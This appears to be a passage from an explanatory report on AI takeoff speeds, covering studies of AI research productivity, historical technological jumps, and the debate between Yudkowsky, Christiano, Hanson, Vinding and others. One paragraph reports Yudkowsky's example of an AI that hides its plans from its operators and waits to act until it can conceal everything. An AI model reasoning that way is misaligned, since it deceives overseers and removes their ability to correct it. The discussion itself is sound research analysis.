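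TFD (2026) reanalysed the raw data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of only 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. Missing tasks could greatly distort such figures. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others, so that the developer's work as a whole is 1.33 times as fast. If the developer keeps every task that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured speed-up is zero.

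Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgment of their own work. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI tools had changed their output. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of the work. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown during a period that includes March 2025, and METR's own staff gave some of the lowest answers in the survey. The groups differ, but both facts suggest the self-reports are too high.

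Anthropic has also used surveys of its own staff as evidence. In one system card, heavy users reported a median gain of twofold. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report and found that the survey in it provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument in the report didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

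None of these studies measures r. A developer who finishes a fixed task faster has more time for other tasks, but the trials didn't measure what happened after the task, and most participants were not doing AI research.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

The largest numbers from the laboratories concern code, and they are the least informative about research. Suppose an AI researcher spends 40 percent of the week writing code, 20 percent waiting for experiments and 40 percent choosing questions, reading results and talking to colleagues. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the same work takes

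0.40 / 8 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.65

of a week, so research is 1.54 times as fast. Even with instant coding, it would be only 1.67 times as fast.

Kwa (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from Anthropic's figures, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agreed. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming a line of code is as useful as it used to be, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The reasoning is that researchers would not write eight times as much code unless it was worth having, and the extra code would be useless if other work were a strict bottleneck.

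The assumption about the value of a line of code is the weak point. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI cuts that to no time at all, research output can at most double. An eightfold increase in code then means at least four times as much code per result. This need not mean anyone is wasting time, because researchers use more code when it is easier to produce. One reader replied to Kwa that their team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

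When faster coding lets researchers prepare ten experiments in the time one used to take, they soon have more experiments than chips to run them on. The value of even faster coding then depends on σ. Researchers can use the time they save to pick the most promising of the ten, which helps, but probably less than running all ten would.

### What would show a self-sustaining loop

A doubled pace of progress would not be enough, even if AI caused all of it. Suppose AI tools triple the research effort once and then stop improving, while everything else continues as before. With a at 0.7 and b at 0.5, the growth rate at first rises 2.2-fold. Ideas then get harder to find sooner than they otherwise would have, and growth falls back towards its old rate. Efficiency ends up at about 4.7 times (3^1.4) the old trend, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged.

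In a self-sustaining loop, the growth rate would keep rising with each generation of models. With p at 1.2, it rises by 15 percent each time efficiency doubles, so it doubles after five doublings of efficiency. If efficiency now grows tenfold a year, those five doublings would take about 14 months. METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to reveal a rise of 15 percent, but a second doubling of the pace by early 2028 should be visible if the benchmarks are still hard enough to measure it. To attribute that rise to a loop, growth in staff, spending and the number of chips would have to be too small to explain it.

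Laboratories could learn more by running experiments than by waiting. For example, a developer could run a real version of Yudkowsky's test with sealed computers by randomly assigning some research teams to use last year's models for several months. If the teams with current models made much faster progress on comparable problems, the developer would have a measurement of AI's contribution instead of a guess. Repeating the test with each new generation would show whether the gain from better AI keeps up with the rising difficulty of research.

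A second experiment could address the dispute over computation by giving some teams ten times as much AI labour but the same number of chips for experiments. If σ is 2.58, and labour and computation start out equally important, those teams' research effort should rise 4.6-fold, whereas it should hardly rise if σ is close to zero.

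## How common jumps are, and the arguments for a sudden AI takeoff

Until laboratories run experiments like these, the case for or against a sudden takeoff depends partly on how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts searched for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including bridge spans and deaths from syphilis. It found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier path. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

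| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of tallest structure | over 1,000 | 5-fold |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | ship size | about 400 | 5-fold |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | message speed | 2,085 | 32-fold |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | message speed | 1,335 | 78-fold |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 | 6-fold |
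| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 | 4-fold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest span | over 100 | 1.9-fold |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | 2,000-fold |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | 35-fold |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a superconductor, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | 3-fold |

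The last column compares each event with the previous record and is approximate. For example, Grace puts the altitude record before the Paris Gun at about a mile, but AI Impacts' own list includes a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803, and the table uses the balloon's altitude.

On average, each trend had one large, clear discontinuity per thousand years, which implies about a 1 percent chance of one in any given decade. But these jumps account for 14 percent of the progress in the average trend.

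The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, since AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump. The count also depends on judgment. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, but Grace considered only 20 of them clear breaks with a well-formed trend. She would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

The collection has no series for computing speed, so it omits the 1944 jump, which probably also equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Its only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years.

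### What kinds of progress jump

Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

A likely reason is that few people work hard on a feature until someone has an unusual need for it. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never carried a full load and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired small shells very inaccurately from 75 miles away, which was good enough for the German army because it mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. In both cases, engineers could probably have built something similar earlier if anyone had wanted it.

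Nuclear weapons are a more worrying precedent, since governments had long wanted powerful explosives. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars turning it into a weapon. A fission bomb also needs a minimum mass of material to explode, so physicists couldn't start with a weak one and improve it gradually.

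Grace doesn't attribute any of the ten jumps to a technology that sped up its own improvement. A nuclear explosion is a feedback loop, but the loop releases the energy of one bomb and doesn't help anyone design the next one.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of slope, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If this pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress after it. But Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions. For example, after the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

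### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster who uses past cases to estimate the odds for AI has to choose a reference class, the group of cases that AI resembles. AI Impacts' 38 trends are a poor match in one respect, because most of them grew slowly.

The first transatlantic flight brought a fourfold gain in speed, equal to 351 years of progress in ships. METR's time horizon for AI doubles about every 3.6 months, so a fourfold gain would equal only about seven months of progress. Even a 2,000-fold gain, like that of nuclear weapons, would equal only 3.3 years. At that pace, none of the ten jumps would count as a discontinuity of even ten years. The rate of 0.1 percent a year is therefore little help in judging how often AI will make a fourfold jump, though such a jump could matter a great deal if it happened within a week.

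A sudden takeoff is also less likely than a jump in general, because the jump has to come at about the point where AI reaches human level. Suppose a technology has a one-in-four chance of a large jump at some point in a century. If the jump is equally likely in every decade, the chance that it comes in one particular decade is 2.5 percent.

People who expect a sudden takeoff think that jumps are much more likely at human level than at other levels. They usually reason from other precedents, such as human evolution or the history of the world economy.

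### Three claims about takeoff

The word "takeoff" covers at least three claims that can be true or false separately:

- AI capabilities will jump within days or months.
- Technology and the economy will grow much faster than today for years.
- One company or country will pull far ahead of all others.

The first transatlantic flight was a jump in capability, but it did not make the economy grow much faster. The Industrial Revolution made the economy grow much faster for generations without a comparable jump in any single year.

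Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the second claim is more likely than the other two. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues for a continuous acceleration spread across the economy rather than a breakthrough within a small group. Hanson's position is similar. Yudkowsky thinks the first and third claims are likely, and that the second may never come true because a jump will come first. Vinding doubts all three claims.

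Even a gradual takeoff could be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and is well beyond human ability within another year. This forecast doesn't require a jump in any single month, but most institutions would struggle to keep up.

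### Whether weaker versions come first

Christiano assumes that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone should build a somewhat weaker AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. He also assumes that the weaker AI would already transform the economy, and that many people would be working to make AI more useful. They would take the easy gains as they appeared, leaving few for a single sudden step.

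Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects that it will. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent in the 2010s. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that even this is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

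In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) discussion, Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions will exist but denies that they must have a large effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost do so. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 did so well enough to start replacing laboratory methods.

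Yudkowsky's most important example is an AI with plans its operators would oppose. It would have good reason to wait if it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, but good reason to act once it could hide everything. A small gain in ability could then cause a large change in behaviour.

Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from raising growth much. Designing a vaccine can already take as little as a day, so an AI that does it in an hour saves almost no time if approval still takes months. He therefore expects world output to stay close to its trend until a takeoff, without first doubling over four years.

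The history of flight supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners. Planes then improved steadily, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic without stopping until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were four times as fast as ships, so steady progress in speed and range produced a jump in how fast the ocean could be crossed.

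Grace notes that the jump in the speed record from missiles was predictable. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its route has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross an ocean, even over the shortest distance. Anyone following the progress of rockets could have worked out that the record would jump as soon as one had enough range. Thresholds make jumps possible even if weaker versions come first, but people who watch the underlying measures may see them coming, though nobody knows which measures those are for AI.

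Events since 2018 partly fit Christiano's description. Weaker AI systems came first and attracted the money that paid for stronger ones. But the world economy has grown by far less than 19 percent a year. Christiano's test concerns the order of events, so this doesn't refute him, and Yudkowsky also expected modest economic effects at this stage.

### Apes and humans

Human evolution is the most commonly cited precedent for a sudden gain in general ability. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only several million years ago, and their brains are similar, although the human brain is about three times as large. Yet only humans build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a mind's design can let it master a far wider range of tasks. AI developers might come across a similar change.

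Christiano answers that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, and a trait that is not being selected for can change abruptly when something else changes. AI developers work directly on making AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to improve more steadily. Yudkowsky objects that this is a reason to set the precedent aside, but not evidence that progress will be smooth. In his view, evolution shows that small changes can produce such large gains, whatever it was selecting for.

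Vinding disputes how much of the gap comes from brains. People who lived 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and in some groups 15 to 20 percent larger, but they had hardly any technology. Culture grew afterwards, including tools, writing and ways of working together. This is a good objection to explaining human success by individual intelligence alone, but it doesn't explain why only humans could accumulate so much culture. That ability may have come from a small change in the brain.

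Past computers offer little evidence on this question, because until recently none had anything like general ability. They can show how fast a known design improves, but not whether an undiscovered design would do much better.

### Whether old growth rates still apply

Yudkowsky has a more general reason to distrust historical trends. People have used agriculture, science and computers to make further discoveries, but have never been able to use those discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could improve the equivalent parts of itself. He therefore expects its growth to be much faster than any past growth that depended on human minds.

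Yudkowsky describes the possible outcomes with the number k from nuclear physics, which here means roughly how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. Suppose, for example, that the gain from research is the natural logarithm of the work put in. A million units of work then bring a gain of 13.8 units. Adding those 13.8 units to the million raises the gain by only about 0.00001 units.

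If k is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the economy's mental work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above 1, the first AI that can keep improving itself does so very quickly, by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers.

The argument weakens the historical evidence against a takeoff, but it is not evidence that k will be large. Yudkowsky's evidence for a takeoff comes mostly from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain apparently did not become exponentially harder. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Estimates of the returns to AI research, which are more direct evidence, fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

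Vinding replies that the change Yudkowsky describes is already well under way. Computers have been far better than people at calculation and memory for decades. If human thinking were the main limit on progress, growth should have risen as machines took over more of that thinking. Instead, growth in the world economy and in computer hardware has slowed.

However, partial automation may be a poor guide to full automation. Suppose machines do part of a research project instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed.

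| Share of the work that machines do | 0 | 50 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the whole project | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Automating the first half of a project only doubles its speed, and harder problems could easily hide that gain. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation makes the project ten times faster. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, is sceptical of a takeoff, but an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2017), makes a similar point about aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but once no pilot is needed, the number of pilots no longer limits output.

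The slow growth of recent decades therefore doesn't rule out a large acceleration when the last few tasks are automated. How abrupt it would be depends on how quickly AI takes over those tasks, some of which may need physical work as well as thinking.

### Tools, bottlenecks and harder ideas

Vinding bases this scepticism on a distinction between two meanings of "intelligence". It can mean an individual's mental abilities or the ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools, energy and cooperation with others. In Vinding's first model, individual mental ability is by far the main limit on technological progress, so AI that surpasses it sets off explosive growth. In the second, it is one limit among many, so an AI that designs a better machine still has to wait for mines, power stations and factories.

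Vinding favours the second model and puts the chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year at less than 20 percent. The main evidence is that progress has always required improving many tools at once, and several important ones have little room left to improve.

The second model still allows for explosive growth. AI could help build more chip factories and power stations, which would allow more AI to run, even if chips never became more efficient. Vinding doubts that hardware and energy production could expand that fast. Such an expansion would take years, so this dispute concerns faster economic growth more than a jump within days. Improvements to software running on existing computers could avoid many of these limits for a while.

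Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. The target of his criticism is the claim that growth would then keep accelerating until AI exceeded humans by several orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- Such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
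- A single step that nobody can speed up can hold back the whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics limit improvement.
- Large gains in computing bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

These reasons differ in strength. The last depends on how one measures intelligence. The second is well established, but it alone would hardly delay a takeoff if ideas for AI get harder to find only as quickly as they did for chips. Thorstad himself says that harder ideas may not severely threaten progress a short way beyond current knowledge. Steps that cannot be sped up are a more serious obstacle, and nobody knows how many of them AI research involves.

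Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the arguments for sustained acceleration. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent machines. His example was Turing, whose somewhat above-average design ability led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

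### The world economy as a precedent

Hanson bases his case for much faster growth on the long history of the economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided that history into a few periods of steady growth, separated by rare and very large accelerations. In rounded figures he has used since, the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900, and the industrial economy about every 15.

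Growth therefore became about 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thinks that machines able to do human mental work could cause such a speedup.

The argument assumes that these periods are a real pattern and that AI will start the next one. Two transitions are very little evidence for a pattern, and nobody measured economic output in prehistory. But the history does show that the whole economy's growth has changed enormously more than once, so we can't dismiss something only because it has never happened at modern growth rates.

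Vinding draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, that the highest growth rates may be in the past. The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. It has doubled about three times since 1960, and according to Vinding, growth had never before been slower at the end of three doublings than at the start.

Another explanation is that higher output used to support more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because companies can turn money into more AI workers. Vinding calls this the most plausible way growth could explode but expects shortages of hardware and energy to prevent it.

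### Looking for early signs in economic data

Nordhaus tested whether the American economy was already approaching such an acceleration. In his model, companies produce goods with labour and information capital, which includes computers and software. If information capital can easily replace labour, companies use more and more of it, and growth accelerates. This can happen even if technology improves at a constant rate. In one simulation, technology improved by 10 percent a year, and growth became explosive after about 70 years.

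The 2017 draft compared the model's predictions with data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | unclear |
| Productivity growth rises | no, it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | yes, but it would reach 80 percent only around 2100 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | no |
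| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | yes, but it would take over a century to dominate |
| Industries outside computing show gains that official figures miss | no |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. Because that share was rising by less than half a percentage point a year, he concluded that an economic singularity was not near. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published version of his paper, a reader counted seven tests, five of which failed.

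In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson praised the study as a good standard for future work but noted that other economic models of a singularity are possible. Participants in the forum discussion objected that the data cover a short period and that the model makes strong assumptions about how technology changes.

Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic acceleration by 2015, but much weaker evidence about AI, since today's systems did not exist then. The tests also assume that an acceleration would approach gradually. If growth depends on AI crossing some threshold, the indicators could stay flat until shortly before it does. Yudkowsky expects this pattern, so Nordhaus's results are not evidence against his view.

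### Whether one group could pull far ahead

Hanson expects very fast growth but rejects the idea that a single project would lead the takeoff. He argues that any one AI system would be small compared with the world economy, so most useful improvements would come from elsewhere, and a project that cut itself off from them would fall behind. Yudkowsky replies that an AI able to improve its own software could make great progress before it needed new factories or outside help.

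Single projects produced several of AI Impacts' ten jumps, but their leads did not always last. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years. Nordhaus expects rivals to copy superintelligent AI too, since even closely guarded military secrets have eventually spread.

A lead matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubled every 3.6 months, a group four years ahead would have about 10,000 times the capability of its rivals. Leads in AI have been much shorter so far. For example, Grok 4 had a lead of about a month over GPT-5.

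A short lead could still become important if growth accelerated. If one laboratory always stayed three months ahead of its nearest rival and capability doubled every 3.6 months, its systems would be 1.8 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time fell to half a month, the same lead would make them 64 times as capable. The claim that one group will pull far ahead therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves, as well as on whether rivals can copy its methods.

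### Changes of mind in 2025 and 2026

Several close observers have revised their views of AI progress since 2025, in different directions. Ryan Greenblatt thought that much larger training runs might bring very fast progress in 2025. By August, progress was somewhat faster than before, but there had been no very large jump, and he lowered his expectations for the next few years. Cotra raised hers in March 2026, although the November measurement of METR's time horizon was close to her original forecast. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, but METR now thinks that newer tools speed them up.

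These revisions concern how fast AI is improving or how useful it already is. They are weak evidence about a jump at human level, because both Christiano and Yudkowsky would expect steady progress before a threshold.
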